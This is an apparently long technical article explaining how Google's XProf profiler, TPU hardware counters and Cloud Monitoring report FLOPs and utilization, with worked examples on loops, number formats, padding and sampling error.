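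HLO Op Stats, the most detailed of the tools, also gives each operation's input shapes, the JAX or TensorFlow operation it came from, and the category XLA assigned to it. XProf adds some categories of its own, such as "convolution fusion". Because XLA can turn a matrix product into a convolution, a user who looks only for rows named "dot" may miss some of the largest multiplications in the program.

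HLO Op Profile arranges the same kind of data as a tree that runs from compiled programs through categories to single operations. According to OpenXLA's *HLO Op Profile Tool*, the table shows utilization percentages, and a card beside it shows absolute rates. Users can expand a fusion to see the operations inside, but these may not have their own metrics, according to a comment in the tool's older TensorFlow source code.

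That source code also shows how the tool calculates utilization. For each operation, it stores t, the operation's share of the time for all operations, and f, the operation's FLOPs as a share of what the core could have done at its peak rate over the whole program. Utilization is f / t, and the wasted share of the program's potential is t − f. According to the comments, one reason for storing fractions is that they don't reveal the hardware's peak rate.

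Users can sort operations by wasted time to find those most worth improving. Consider a program with three operations:

| Operation | Share of time (t) | Reported utilization | Wasted share (t − f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large matrix product | 60% | 95% | 3% |
| Small matrix product | 20% | 10% | 18% |
| Pallas kernel | 20% | 0% | 20% |

The Pallas kernel comes first in the list even if it is running close to the chip's peak. It also lowers the reported utilization for the whole program. The reported figure for the three operations together is 59%, but if the kernel's true utilization were 90%, the correct total would be 77%.

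*Compute Breakdown* instead leaves operations without a FLOP estimate, including such kernels, out of its average. For this program, the result would be 74% utilization, covering 80% of the time. The instructions require the assistant to report both numbers, because a utilization of 22% describes much less of a program when it covers 28% of the computing time than when it covers 95%.

Framework Op Stats lists the JAX or TensorFlow operations that run on the host and the TPU. OpenXLA's *Framework Op Stats Tool* describes columns for occurrences and several measures of time, but none for FLOPs, so errors in the compiler's operation count don't affect the tool. It still depends on the compiler to link each operation on the chip to its name in the framework.

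Operation names can be misleading. *Compute Breakdown* describes a model with layers whose names contained "kda", after the attention method they used, but which also contained large feed-forward networks. Searching the operation names for "kda" attributed 79% of the computing time to this form of attention. Limiting the search to the attention kernels gave 27.5%. The durations were the same in both cases, so more precise timing would not have corrected the mistake.

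Roofline Analysis shows whether arithmetic or memory limits a program. OpenXLA's *Roofline Model Tool* gives the formula

highest possible FLOP/s = min(operational intensity × peak memory bandwidth, peak FLOP/s).

Operational intensity is the number of FLOPs per byte of memory traffic. For a v5e, the two limits are equal at 197 trillion / 800 billion, or about 246 FLOPs per byte. An operation below this point can't reach the peak rate because memory can't supply data fast enough. The large multiplication, at 5,461 FLOPs per byte, is far above it.

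A wrong estimate can put an operation on the wrong side of that line. An operation that performs 300 FLOPs per byte is limited by arithmetic on a v5e. If XLA counts only half the FLOPs, the operation's apparent intensity falls to 150, and the tool would classify it as limited by memory. An engineer relying on that classification would try to reduce memory traffic even though the matrix unit was the limit. Timing the operation doesn't help, because operational intensity is calculated without any measured quantity.

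The tool plots the operations that took the most time, up to 1,000 of them, as well as points for the whole profile, each complete step and the average step. One of the whole-profile points is an exception to the hybrid method because its FLOP/s figure comes from hardware performance counters. A user can compare it with the neighboring point for the same period, which uses XLA's estimate. If the two differ widely, it may be because the program spends much of its time in custom kernels.

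Google advises caution with some figures for custom kernels, including "Compared to program optimal FLOPS" and "Goodput efficiency", which may not work at all for these kernels.

### Normalizing for number formats

Like Ironwood, the v6e is twice as fast with 8-bit inputs. Its peak rate is 1,836 TFLOP/s for 8-bit integers (int8) and 918 for bf16, so a utilization figure depends on which peak is used. Suppose a v6e runs the [1024, 4096] by [4096, 4096] layer from the previous section in int8 and takes 20 microseconds. The layer needs 0.0344 TFLOP, so its rate is 1,718 TFLOP/s. Its utilization would be 187% if measured against the bf16 peak.

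XProf therefore reports the rate in two forms. Model GFLOPS/s uses XLA's operation count unchanged. Normalized GFLOPS/s adjusts the count for the operation's number format, by default relative to bf16. An int8 operation on a v6e would count for half as much as a bf16 operation. The layer's normalized rate is 859 TFLOP/s, which is 94% of the bf16 peak, so the layer also runs at 94% of the chip's int8 peak.

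The adjustment changes any total calculated from normalized figures. A model with 32 of these layers needs 1.10 TFLOP. If all the layers run in int8, the normalized total is 0.55 TFLOP. If half run in int8 and half in bf16, it is 0.82 TFLOP. The normalized total is useful for judging efficiency because it is proportional to the least time the chip would need. It is no longer a count of operations, because the same int8 program would have a normalized total of 1.10 TFLOP on a chip with the same peak rate for both formats.

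*Compute Breakdown* flags fusions whose inputs may be in an 8-bit format while the output is in bf16. If the hardware multiplies at the 8-bit rate but the calculation uses the bf16 peak, the reported utilization can be up to twice the true figure.

A similar factor-of-two error can come from how a device is defined. An Ironwood chip has two TensorCores, and each appears in the trace as a separate device, so *Compute Breakdown* uses a peak of 1,153.5 TFLOP/s for each, half the chip's peak. Dividing one core's rate by the full chip's peak would give half the correct utilization.

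### Loops and branches

Counting the loop body only once reduced XLA's estimate for the 32-layer model from 1.10 TFLOP to 0.034 TFLOP. A profile can largely correct this error because it lists each operation inside the loop in its own row, with its number of occurrences.

Suppose each pass through the loop takes 200 microseconds on a v5e. During one training step, the row for the multiplication would show 32 occurrences and a total time of 6.4 milliseconds. Multiplying the estimate for one run by the occurrences gives

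32 · 0.0344 = 1.10 TFLOP.

The rate is 172 TFLOP/s, or 87% of the peak. Changing `unroll` doesn't affect the total of 32 multiplications. With `unroll=4`, the loop body contains four copies of the multiplication and runs eight times.

OpenXLA's guides define occurrences and rates but don't explicitly describe multiplying an operation's FLOPs by its number of occurrences. The older TensorFlow source code has a field called `raw_flops` for the "Total floating-point operations performed" and another for the elapsed time, and it defines its metrics as always being totals. XProf therefore probably adds up the FLOPs from every run of an operation. Users can test this on their own version by profiling the same loop with 32 and then 64 layers. Both the occurrences and the total FLOPs should double, while the rate stays about the same.

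The row for the loop itself, the While operation, gives the total time for all 32 passes, but XLA's FLOP estimate for it may cover only one. In that case, dividing 0.0344 TFLOP by 6.4 milliseconds gives 5.4 TFLOP/s, or less than 3% utilization, although the loop is running at 87%. Adding the loop's FLOPs to those of the operations inside it would also count one layer twice. *Compute Breakdown* avoids both errors by leaving While operations out of its tables and reporting their time separately.

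Occurrence counts also show which branch of a conditional ran. The compiler assumes that the program takes the branch that needs the most computation, but only operations in the branch it takes produce trace events. If a loop reaches a conditional 1,000 times and takes a 1 GFLOP branch 900 times and a 10 GFLOP branch 100 times, the events add up to 1,900 GFLOP. The static estimate for the program would include 10 GFLOP. The same method works for loops whose length depends on the data, because the trace records how many passes ran.

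Counting how many times an operation ran doesn't correct the compiler's estimate for each run. If XLA assigns a Pallas kernel zero FLOPs, the total for 32 runs is still zero. OpenXLA's *XProf Kernel User Guide* describes these kernels as "black boxes" in ordinary event traces too, so those traces don't help.

### How much of a run a profile covers

These totals cover only the period that the user profiled. A programmer can mark that period in the code with `start_trace` and `stop_trace`. OpenXLA's example multiplies two 5,000 × 5,000 matrices between these calls, which takes 250 GFLOP. The code waits for the result before stopping the trace, because otherwise the trace could stop while the chip was still working, and the profile might miss some or all of the multiplication.

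For an on-demand capture, the user instead requests a duration in milliseconds while the program runs. A profile usually covers only a few training steps, and an option can limit how many chips XProf profiles for each task. Estimating the FLOPs of a whole job from a profile therefore requires assuming that any unprofiled steps and chips did similar work.

For steady training, using one step to represent the whole run is often reasonable because every step runs the same compiled program on data of the same shape, but the choice of step still matters. An earlier version of the tool behind *Compute Breakdown* automatically selected the middle step of a profile, which sometimes fell in an idle period while the program was warming up. The current version selects the step with the most operations. This avoids idle steps, but multiplying that step's count by the number of steps could overstate the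 run's total if other steps perform far fewer operations.

XProf's always-on mode, which Google calls continuous profiling snapshots, helps engineers catch slowdowns that may last only a few seconds and end before a normal capture starts. It keeps a 90-second buffer of trace data in about 2 GB of the host's memory, and the user's code can save the buffer's contents when something goes wrong. Google says each packet of trace data takes about 7 microseconds of processor time.

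Ninety seconds is about 0.003% of a 30-day training run. Saving the buffer every 90 seconds would in principle cover the whole run, but the 28,800 snapshots, at 2 GB each, would fill about 58 TB for every host. Google presents the feature as a flight recorder for investigating anomalies, and the most recent data are usually enough for that.

The snapshots also save information that helps interpret the timings. A small background service reads the chip's voltage and frequency state, which can show whether a slow clock made an operation slow. The service also reads counters of dropped trace records. Some records are lost if the chip produces them faster than the system can store them, so an operation that ran 32 times might appear to have run only 30 times. Its total FLOPs would then be about 6% too low, even if the estimate for each run were perfect.

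## What the chip's own counters record

A hardware counter on a TPU records a matrix instruction whether XLA generated it from an ordinary matrix product or a programmer wrote it in a Pallas kernel. It can therefore count matrix instructions in kernels that XLA can't analyze. It also includes every pass through a loop and leaves out branches that didn't run.

XProf's opening screen shows one figure of this kind for TPUs, the utilization percentage of the matrix unit (MXU). According to OpenXLA's *Overview Page*, XProf takes it from hardware performance counters and shows it only for training runs. XProf identifies these runs by looking for backpropagation operations, which calculate how to adjust the model's weights.

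OpenXLA's documentation is inconsistent on this point. Its guide to custom calls lists this overview among the tools that show 0.0% MXU utilization for Pallas kernels, but a working counter wouldn't stay at zero while the MXU was multiplying. The zero may appear because a kernel tested on its own has no backward pass, so XProf treats the profile as inference and uses XLA's estimate. Users can check this by profiling a training program whose matrix products are all in Pallas kernels. If the overview shows utilization well above zero, the figure can't come from XLA's estimates.

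### The Utilization Viewer

XProf's Utilization Viewer converts counter readings into percentages for parts of the chip. It draws two bar charts for the execution units and two for memory transfers, covering both cores of a two-core chip. Each percentage is the amount achieved divided by the theoretical peak, and hovering over a bar shows both amounts. The formulas for the execution units come from OpenXLA's *Utilization Viewer*.

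| Unit | What the chip counts | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar unit | `count_s0_instruction` + `count_s1_instruction` | count / (2 × cycles) |
| Vector arithmetic units | `count_v0_instruction` + `count_v1_instruction` | count / (2 × cycles) |
| Vector loads | `count_vector_load` | count / cycles |
| Vector stores | `count_vector_store` | count / cycles |
| Matrix unit | `count_matmul` | count / (cycles / 8) |
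| Transpose unit | `count_transpose` | count / (cycles / 8) |
| Reduction and permutation unit | `count_rpu_instruction` | count / (cycles / 8) |

The divisors reflect how often each unit can accept an instruction. The scalar unit can accept two per cycle. The MXU can accept one every eight cycles, so its maximum over 10 million cycles is 1.25 million instructions. If `count_matmul` reads 940,000 over that period, the MXU's utilization is 940,000 / 1,250,000, or about 75%.

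This percentage covers the whole profiling period. If the capture had run for another 10 million cycles after the program finished, the same 940,000 instructions would have given a utilization of 38%. XProf's operation tables avoid this problem because they divide by the duration of each operation, although their FLOP counts come from XLA.

In the v5e example, a 10% slower clock would have lowered the estimate-based utilization from 95% to 85%. The Utilization Viewer's percentage would have stayed about the same, unless the program was waiting for something with its own clock, such as memory. The viewer compares instructions with cycles, and a slower clock produces fewer of both per second.

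For memory transfers, the viewer uses counters of bytes moved to report the share of available bandwidth used on 14 paths between the on-chip memories, HBM, the host and the links to other chips. A single counter covers transfers from BMem, one of the on-chip memories, to both VMEM and other chips, so the viewer can't show how much data went to each.

These byte counts can reveal errors in XLA's memory estimates, such as its estimate of 3.22 GB for the large v5e multiplication, because the counter for transfers from HBM to VMEM includes every repeated read of a block.

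Google's March 2026 announcement of the viewer gave an example with an average "MXU bus utilization" of 7.3%. A bus carries data to and from a unit, while the published formula counts instructions. Google may have meant the same measure in both cases, but readers would need to know that before comparing the percentages.

### The raw counters

The execution-unit percentages use nine event counters and a count of cycles. XProf's Perf Counters tool lists the rest of the more than 16,000 counters in a table by name, with their values in decimal and hexadecimal. Users can filter the table by host, chip or name, or select a set such as "issue", which contains the counters for issued instructions. The tool hides counters that read zero unless the user chooses to show them.

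According to OpenXLA's *Perf Counters*, the profiler usually clears the counters at the start of a capture and reads them once at the end, which gives a total for that period. If the system drops some trace records, a total built from trace events will be too low, but the counter total is unaffected. However, a single total can't show which operation caused the events or when they happened, and it excludes anything before the capture.

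Google hasn't publicly documented what most of these counters mean, and their names mainly show where the counters are on the chip. For example, `vf_chip_die0_tc_tcs_tc_misc_tcs_stats_tcs_stats_counters` in a name shows that the counter belongs to the TensorCore on the first die, but doesn't identify the event it counts. OpenXLA explains the handful of counters that the Utilization Viewer uses and gives one-line descriptions of a few preset groups, such as "TC_MEMORY" for memory overhead on the TensorCore.

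The v6e code that Toulme saved has separate instructions for loading weights, multiplying and retrieving results, and `count_matmul` presumably counts only the ones that multiply. Each instruction also specifies which array it uses. A v6e has two arrays, but Toulme's first multiplication runs entirely on `mxu0`. OpenXLA doesn't explain whether `count_matmul` adds up the instructions for all the arrays in a core or covers only one.

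### Sampling counters during a run

From Ironwood (v7) onward, XProf can read selected counters repeatedly during a profile and plot them on the timeline, so users can connect hardware activity with particular operations. Google used this feature to show that a matrix kernel spent much of its time waiting for data.

In periodic mode, XProf reads the counters at a fixed interval, for which OpenXLA gives a minimum of one microsecond and a default of 10 milliseconds. A simpler preset for kernel profiling reads a standard group of TensorCore counters every microsecond. Users can add other counters by naming a preset group in the profiler's settings. To add a single counter, they find its row in the Perf Counters table and enter the row number minus one.

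Five counters stored in 16 bits each and read every microsecond produce 10 MB of data per second for each core, before any timestamps. Users can reduce this by storing each reading in as few as 8 bits or by dropping its lowest bits. If they drop four bits, a reading of 1,003 becomes 62 in the trace, which the Trace Viewer multiplies by 16 and displays as 992.

Small storage sizes can also cause a larger error. A 16-bit number can't go above 65,535, and a cycle counter on a 2 GHz core passes that value after 33 microseconds. If XProf keeps only the lowest 16 bits, the stored number then restarts from zero. Software can correct for this when the readings are one microsecond apart, but at the default interval the number would restart about 300 times between readings, and the total would be lost. The default size of 64 bits avoids the problem.

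The other mode reads the counters at particular points in the program, such as the start or end of a custom call. Subtracting the start reading from the end reading gives the number of events during the call. For a Pallas kernel, this could provide the matrix instruction count missing from XLA's analysis. It also works for kernels that finish in less than a microsecond, which periodic sampling could miss.

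A user can't sample every counter at once, because Google sets a limit of 28 per core. Google describes a configuration of four SparseCores with 28 counters each. An engineer studying both arithmetic and memory traffic may have to leave out parts of each or run the program again with different settings.

The height of a counter's line in the Trace Viewer shows the highest raw counter value in that interval, not a percentage. Google gives the example of a counter that increases by 100 cycles during 500 nanoseconds on a 2 GHz core. The core runs 1,000 cycles in that time, so the unit was busy 10% of the time. That calculation works for a counter of busy cycles. If the counter instead recorded 100 matrix instructions that each occupied the MXU for eight cycles, the unit would have been busy 80% of the time.

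### Instruction bundles in the trace

The Trace Viewer can also show rows for a hand-written kernel's use of the matrix, vector and scalar units. These rows describe the kernel's LLO bundles and don't come from the sampled counters, though both appear on the same timeline.

To create them, the compiler adds trace instructions to the kernel, and the chip records when it reaches each one. By default, consecutive trace instructions are no more than 10 bundles apart. The compiler places them in spare positions where it can and otherwise adds a new bundle, which slightly changes the program being measured. XProf then fills in the times between these measured times using an estimate of how many cycles each instruction takes.

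The utilization percentages in these rows come from static analysis of the instructions, according to Google's June article, which includes a screenshot with one of the rows labeled "Static LLO Region". Google's March announcement had instead described the percentages as an alternative to "relying on static compiler estimates".

Suppose a stretch of 80 bundles contains ten matrix instructions for one array, and each takes eight cycles. They could keep the array busy for all 80 cycles. If the chip then waits 720 cycles for data, the array is busy only 10% of the time. Static analysis gives the same utilization with or without the wait because the instructions are the same. Google's article describes a block that static analysis marks as 100% utilized, although the MXU sits idle during a slow scalar operation and again while waiting for HBM.

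OpenXLA tested bundle tracing on ten runs of the FlashAttention kernel. Static analysis counts instructions in the program text, so it found 103,224 on a v6e whether or not runtime tracing was on. Turning on runtime tracing increased the trace from 19.8 MB to 127 MB and made the kernel disappear from the summary of kernel times. On an Ironwood system, the trace grew from 115 MB to 1.42 GB, and the kernel's reported duration fell from 29.7 to 27.1 milliseconds. OpenXLA therefore recommends leaving runtime tracing off unless users need that much detail.

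Access to all these figures depends on the chip and software version.

| Feature | TPU generations | Software |
|---|---|---|
| MXU utilization on the overview | TPUs in general, for training runs | No minimum version given |
| Perf Counters and Utilization Viewer | v7, with support for older chips unclear | Nightly builds, according to the guides |
| Static LLO analysis | Any supported TPU, including v4, v5e and v6e | XProf 2.24.0 and libtpu 0.0.42 |
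| Runtime LLO tracing | Any supported TPU | JAX 0.11.0 and libtpu 0.0.44 |
| Counter sampling | v7 onward | No minimum version given |

Nightly builds are development versions available before an official release. The guides may be out of date, because the release notes in OpenXLA's *XProf v2.22.2* list both counter tools under version 2.21.6, from March 2026. Those notes mention counter identifiers and Utilization Viewer code specifically for v7. OpenXLA also says that every accelerator has hardware counters, so the limit on older TPUs may come from the public software rather than the chips.

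### Google's ranking of the metrics

Google's June 2026 "Hierarchy of Trust" ranks XProf's metrics in two levels. Google rates metrics derived from hardware registers, including HBM utilization, as fully trustworthy and places them in the upper level. It places estimates such as "Compared to program optimal FLOPS" and "Goodput efficiency" in the lower level because they depend on XLA's cost models, and hand-written kernels bypass the compiler's standard passes.

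The ranking makes sense for an engineer who wants to know whether the MXU is active. A register can record instructions that XLA has no information about, and its reading includes the effect of delays that static analysis misses. But a utilization percentage also depends on the formula applied to that reading, and Google's rating doesn't show that the formula is correct.

The MXU formula assumes that each instruction takes eight cycles. When OpenXLA estimates times within LLO traces, it assumes that a matrix instruction takes eight cycles for 32-bit inputs, but two for packed bf16 inputs and one for integers. If the 940,000 instructions in the earlier example were bf16 and occupied the MXU for two cycles each, the MXU would have been busy 19% of the time instead of 75%, even though the counter reading would be just as accurate.

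One set of numbers may describe a single array and the other all the arrays together. Four arrays that each accept an instruction every eight cycles can together accept one every two cycles, which would explain the bf16 figure for a v5e. This explanation doesn't work for a v6e, which has only two arrays but the same two-cycle figure in OpenXLA's table.

It is also unclear from the public tests whether the counters are accurate. XProf's developers added an automated test that multiplies two matrices, performs an addition and then checks that the profile contains counter data. The release notes don't mention comparing the readings with the expected number of instructions. That would be a much stronger test, because the matrices' dimensions are known in advance.

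A metric's name also isn't enough to place it in the ranking. XProf can obtain HBM traffic from hardware counters, but the memory bandwidth in HLO Op Stats uses XLA's estimate of bytes. Someone who read Google's list and then looked up memory bandwidth in HLO Op Stats could mistake an estimate for a hardware measurement.

### From matrix instructions to FLOPs

One matrix instruction performs thousands of multiplications and additions. If it sends r rows of input through an array with h rows and w columns, the conversion is

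FLOPs = instructions × 2 · r · h · w.

The v5e is the easiest chip to do this for. Its arrays are 128 × 128, and How To Scale Your Model describes a fully occupied array as multiplying an 8 × 128 block of bf16 inputs by a 128 × 128 block of weights every eight cycles. The Utilization Viewer also allows one instruction every eight cycles. If these refer to the same step, each instruction performs

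2 · 8 · 128 · 128 = 262,144 FLOPs.

At a 1.5 GHz clock, one array would accept 187.5 million instructions per second and perform 49.2 TFLOP/s. The chip's four arrays would together reach 197 TFLOP/s, which matches the published peak. This supports the conversion, but several parts of the conversion are still inferences.

| Part of the v5e conversion | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Array size | 128 × 128 | Published |
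| Arrays in the core | 4 | Published |
| Cycles per instruction | 8 | Published for the Utilization Viewer, without naming a generation |
| Rows per instruction | 8 | Inferred by combining the two published descriptions |
| Arrays included in `count_matmul` | 1 or 4 | Unknown |
| Number format | bf16 | Assumed, and has to come from the program |

With this conversion, 940,000 instructions represent 0.246 TFLOP. If the counter covers only one of the four arrays and the other three do the same amount of work, the chip has performed 0.986 TFLOP. Uncertainty about how many arrays the counter covers can alone change the estimate by a factor of four.

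A multiplication of known size could settle this. The 17.59 TFLOP example from *TPU Profiling* requires exactly 2⁴⁴ FLOPs. At 262,144 FLOPs per instruction, it needs 67.1 million instructions, or 16.8 million per array. A reading near 67.1 million would suggest that the counter covers all four arrays, and a reading near 16.8 million would suggest that it covers one. If each instruction carried 16 rows instead of eight, the two possible readings would be 33.6 million and 8.4 million. The tester would need access to `count_matmul` on a v5e, or have to repeat the test on an Ironwood chip.

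The newer chips show why a conversion for one generation may not work for another. In the v6e code that Toulme quotes, the compiler packs pairs of 32-bit registers into bf16, then issues one matrix instruction for an input of 16 rows. A register that holds 8 × 128 numbers in 32-bit format can hold 16 × 128 in bf16, so one instruction may well carry all 16 rows. The next table compares the clock speeds needed to reach the published bf16 peaks, assuming each array accepts one instruction every eight cycles.

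| Chip | Arrays per core | Rows per instruction | FLOPs per instruction | Clock needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | 4 | 8 | 262,144 | 1.5 GHz |
| v6e | 2 | 8 | 1,048,576 | 3.5 GHz |
| v6e | 2 | 16 | 2,097,152 | 1.75 GHz |
| v7 | 2 (assumed) | 8 | 1,048,576 | 4.4 GHz |
| v7 | 2 (assumed) | 16 | 2,097,152 | 2.2 GHz |

The 16-row version implies more believable clock speeds for both newer chips. Their arrays would then perform two multiply-adds per cell in each cycle, which would also explain the v6e's puzzling peak rate. SemiAnalysis' *Matrix Multiply Unit* instead gives 65,536 multiply-adds per cycle for the larger array, or one per cell, which fits the eight-row version and requires the higher clock speeds. Without a test or better documentation, we can't tell which of two FLOP totals, one twice the other, a count of v6e instructions represents.

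A v5e's peak is 394 trillion operations per second for 8-bit integers, twice its bf16 rate, so an 8-bit instruction may process twice as many rows as a bf16 instruction, or the same number in half the time. If it processes twice as many rows, each instruction represents 524,288 operations. If it takes half the time, it still represents 262,144, but the Utilization Viewer's formula could give values up to 200%. A total that combines bf16 and 8-bit instructions doesn't show how many there were of each.

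The user's source code doesn't always show which number format the chip uses. The arrays in Toulme's program are all 32-bit, but XLA converts them to bf16 before using the MXU. To interpret the count, someone has to inspect the compiled instructions or test the same program under controlled conditions. A counter reading doesn't rely on XLA's operation estimate, but converting it to FLOPs still requires knowing what the compiler produced.

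Vector instruction counts are even harder to convert to FLOPs, because many of the instructions aren't arithmetic. The smallest kernel in Toulme's program multiplies 16 numbers by a constant, adds another constant and takes the square root. Excluding loads, stores and the square root, the kernel has eight vector instructions. Three of these multiply or add, while the others compare values, select between them or manipulate bits. Each instruction also operates on a register with 1,024 positions, of which only 16 contain useful values. Counting 1,024 FLOPs for each of the eight instructions would give 8,192, whereas XLA's rules give 32 FLOPs and 16 transcendental operations for the same calculation.

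These errors have little effect on the total for a program dominated by large matrix products, but they would matter much more for one that does most of its work on the vector unit.

### Padding

A matrix's dimensions often don't match those of the array, so XLA pads the matrix to fit. SemiAnalysis notes that every padded cell still uses a multiply-add. If XLA pads a dimension of 100 to 128, only 100/128, or 78%, of the arithmetic is useful. If both dimensions of the weight matrix are 100, the useful share falls to 61%.

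The Utilization Viewer counts instructions, so its figures include work done on padding. If an MXU is busy 75% of the time multiplying matrices with one dimension padded from 100 to 128, it spends the equivalent of 59% of the time on useful work.

Larger arrays need larger matrices to fill them. SemiAnalysis gives the example of attention heads, whose dimension is often 128 or 64. On a 256-wide array, at most 50% of the attention multiplications are useful with a head dimension of 128, and at most 25% with a dimension of 64. The same model could therefore produce a higher converted FLOP count on a v6e than on a v5e without doing more useful arithmetic.

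XLA's static count normally uses the original dimensions. Consider a [1024, 4096] array multiplied by a [4096, 100] array on a v5e. XLA counts

2 · 1,024 · 4,096 · 100 = 0.839 billion FLOPs.

The hardware divides the inputs into 128 groups of eight rows and the summed dimension's 4,096 entries into 32 blocks of 128. The 100 output columns fit in one padded block. This takes 128 · 32 = 4,096 instructions, which convert to 1.074 billion FLOPs. The hardware count is 28% higher, though both counts may be correct.

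The gap disappears if the programmer adds the padding before calling XLA. The array in the HLO graph is then [4096, 128], and XLA also counts 1.074 billion FLOPs. Comparing the two totals reveals padding that the compiler adds but not padding already in the program.

Padding can also affect the rows of the input. When a language model generates text for a single user, it may multiply one row of activations by a large weight matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, this requires 33.6 million useful FLOPs. If the v5e always processes eight rows, the multiplication takes 1,024 matrix instructions, equivalent to 268 million FLOPs. Serving eight users together would take the same 1,024 instructions and do eight times as much useful work.

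## What Google Cloud monitoring reports from running TPUs

An XProf capture usually covers a few training steps, but Google Cloud monitoring collects readings for as long as a TPU is running, so it can show whether a chip stayed busy for a month. Nearly all the readings of how heavily a chip is used are percentages.

Cloud Monitoring, Google Cloud's general service for graphs and alerts, stores the readings. The TPU Monitoring Library, part of libtpu, lets a Python program request the current values. The `tpu-info` command prints similar values in a terminal, but it needs a running program in a framework such as JAX, according to Google Cloud's *Monitor with tpu-info CLI*.

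### From the chip to the dashboard

In 2026, Google launched the AI Telemetry Collector, a program that runs inside the customer's virtual machine and sends TPU readings to Cloud Monitoring. It is a specialized version of the collector from OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for monitoring software. According to Google Cloud's *Monitor TPU VMs*, the runtime receiver and the host receiver gather the data.

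The runtime receiver gets its readings from libtpu. For the duty cycle, libtpu records how many cycles the chip spent executing programs and converts this to a percentage. Chatterjee and Nasiri explain in *Stop Training Blind* that the receiver then requests the value from a small server on the same virtual machine. The collector adds the project, zone and virtual machine to the reading, gives the metric its standard name and sends the reading to Monarch, Google's monitoring database.

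The host receiver bypasses libtpu and reads TensorCore and memory bandwidth utilization from the chip over the PCIe bus, which connects the chip to its host computer. The collector then labels and sends these readings in the same way.

| Metric | Where the collector gets it | When no program is running |
|---|---|---|
| Duty cycle | libtpu | No reading |
| Memory used and memory allocated | libtpu | No reading |
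| TensorCore utilization | The device | Still available |
| Memory bandwidth utilization | The device | Still available |

A gap in the duty cycle graph may mean that the chip was idle, but it can have other causes. For example, Google Cloud's *Monitor Cloud TPU VMs*, a guide to an older set of metrics, lists JAX 0.4.14 as the first version that supports this metric. A program using an earlier version of JAX could keep the chip busy without producing any readings.

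Users can also get TensorCore utilization through libtpu, using the TPU Monitoring Library. Google doesn't say whether the library and the host receiver read the same register or use the same sampling schedule.

### Duty cycle, memory bandwidth and chip counts

By default, libtpu calculates the duty cycle, the share of time the chip was running a program, over five-second periods. Users can change the period through a libtpu setting, according to Google Cloud's *TPU Monitoring Library*. Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), a service for running software in containers, has its own version, which Google Cloud defines over a 10-second period and samples every 60 seconds, so its readings cover one sixth of the time.

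A chip waiting for data in the middle of a program still counts as active. In the *TPU Profiling* example where the chip multiplied for 1.43 milliseconds and communicated for 12, the duty cycle would be 100% if the program ran without a break, although the chip averaged only about 10% of its peak rate. Similarly, in sample `tpu-info` output for a machine with four v6e chips, all four have a duty cycle of 100% but TensorCore utilization between 13.6% and 14.8%.

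Memory bandwidth utilization is the bandwidth a program used divided by the maximum the chip supports over the same period. A v6e that moves 819 GB/s to and from HBM would be at 50%. Unlike the bandwidth in XProf's HLO Op Stats, this reading comes from the device, so it should include blocks that a program reads more than once. However, Google doesn't say which counter it uses.

Other metrics count chips. "Active chips" is the number of chips that aren't idle, and "utilized chips" is the sum of their utilizations, each expressed as a fraction from 0 to 1. Google doesn't say which measure of utilization it uses. For the four chips in the `tpu-info` output, the sum would be 4.0 using duty cycle but 0.56 using TensorCore utilization.

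Customers with large reservations can also see how many of their chips reach each stage of use. Google Cloud's *Monitor fleetwide capacity* gives these ratios:

- availability rate = available chips / committed chips
- scheduling rate = scheduled chips / committed chips
- activation rate = active chips / scheduled chips

Committed chips are those the customer has purchased, and scheduled chips are healthy ones that Google has assigned to a virtual machine. Suppose a customer has 1,000 committed chips, of which 980 are available, 900 are scheduled and 810 are active. The availability rate is 98%, and the other two rates are both 90%. The 810 active chips could be running at any fraction of their peak rate.

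The older set of metrics includes TensorCore idle duration, the time since a core was last in use. The value returns to zero whenever the core becomes active, so a reading of one hour should rule out any activity during that hour, including between readings. Google Cloud's documentation lists the unit as seconds, but its instructions for an alert after 24 hours use a threshold of 86,400,000, the number of milliseconds in a day.

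### Two definitions of TensorCore utilization

Of all the monitoring metrics, TensorCore utilization comes closest to a measure of arithmetic. For Cloud Monitoring, Google defines it as

utilization = TensorCore operations performed / TensorCore operations supported,

with both numbers covering the same sample period. Google Cloud uses the same definition for GKE. The guide to the TPU Monitoring Library instead describes the metric as "the percentage of operations that are part of the TensorCore operations".

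These definitions can give very different results. Suppose a TensorCore could perform 1,000 operations in a sample period but performs 140, while the chip's SparseCores perform 60. The Cloud Monitoring definition gives 140 / 1,000, or 14%. If the total in the library's definition includes SparseCore operations, that definition gives 140 / 200, or 70%. If the SparseCores performed no operations, it would give 100%, however long the TensorCore was idle.

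The `tpu-info` output fits the Cloud Monitoring definition better than the library's. Under the library's definition, readings of about 14% would mean that about 86% of operations ran outside the TensorCore, which would be strange for most neural networks. The library's guide may describe the same metric badly.

It is also unclear what counts as an operation. The metric could count FLOPs, matrix instructions or all instructions for the core's matrix, vector and scalar units. A program that mostly calculates exponentials on the vector unit would have high utilization if every instruction counts, but almost none if only matrix instructions do. The supported maximum is also unclear, because a chip's peak rate depends on the number format.

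The older list also includes MXU utilization, for which Google provides no formula. Google reports this metric per worker and TensorCore utilization per accelerator. The inclusion of both suggests that they measure different things, but the newer Compute Engine list has only TensorCore utilization. Google doesn't say whether either metric uses the matrix instruction counter behind XProf's Utilization Viewer.

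Users could run two programs to test whether TensorCore utilization counts vector instructions as well as matrix work. The first would repeat a large matrix multiplication, such as the v5e example that reached 95% of peak, and the second would do only elementwise arithmetic on data already in VMEM. If utilization is near 95% for the first and near zero for the second, the metric mainly measures matrix work. If it is high for both, it also counts vector instructions.

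General advice about good values for TensorCore utilization is hard to apply until someone settles the metric's definition. Chatterjee and Nasiri suggest an alert when it falls below 70% during training. The program in Google's `tpu-info` example would trigger this alert if it were a training run.

### Ten microseconds in every second

According to Google Cloud, the library samples TensorCore utilization for 10 microseconds every second, and users can't change this rate. The samples cover 1/100,000 of the time, or 36 milliseconds per hour.

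A small sample can still give an accurate average, just as a poll of a few thousand people can describe a country. Suppose a core is busy half the time and each sample finds it either fully busy or idle. If the samples are independent, the standard error of an average over n samples is

√(0.5 · 0.5 / n).

For one hour, this is 0.83 percentage points, so the hourly average would be within about 1.6 points of the true value 95% of the time.

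| Period | Samples | Time observed | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 60 | 0.6 ms | 6.5 |
| 1 hour | 3,600 | 36 ms | 0.83 |
| 1 day | 86,400 | 0.86 s | 0.17 |
| 30 days | 2,592,000 | 26 s | 0.03 |

If some samples find the core partly busy, they vary less and the standard error is smaller.

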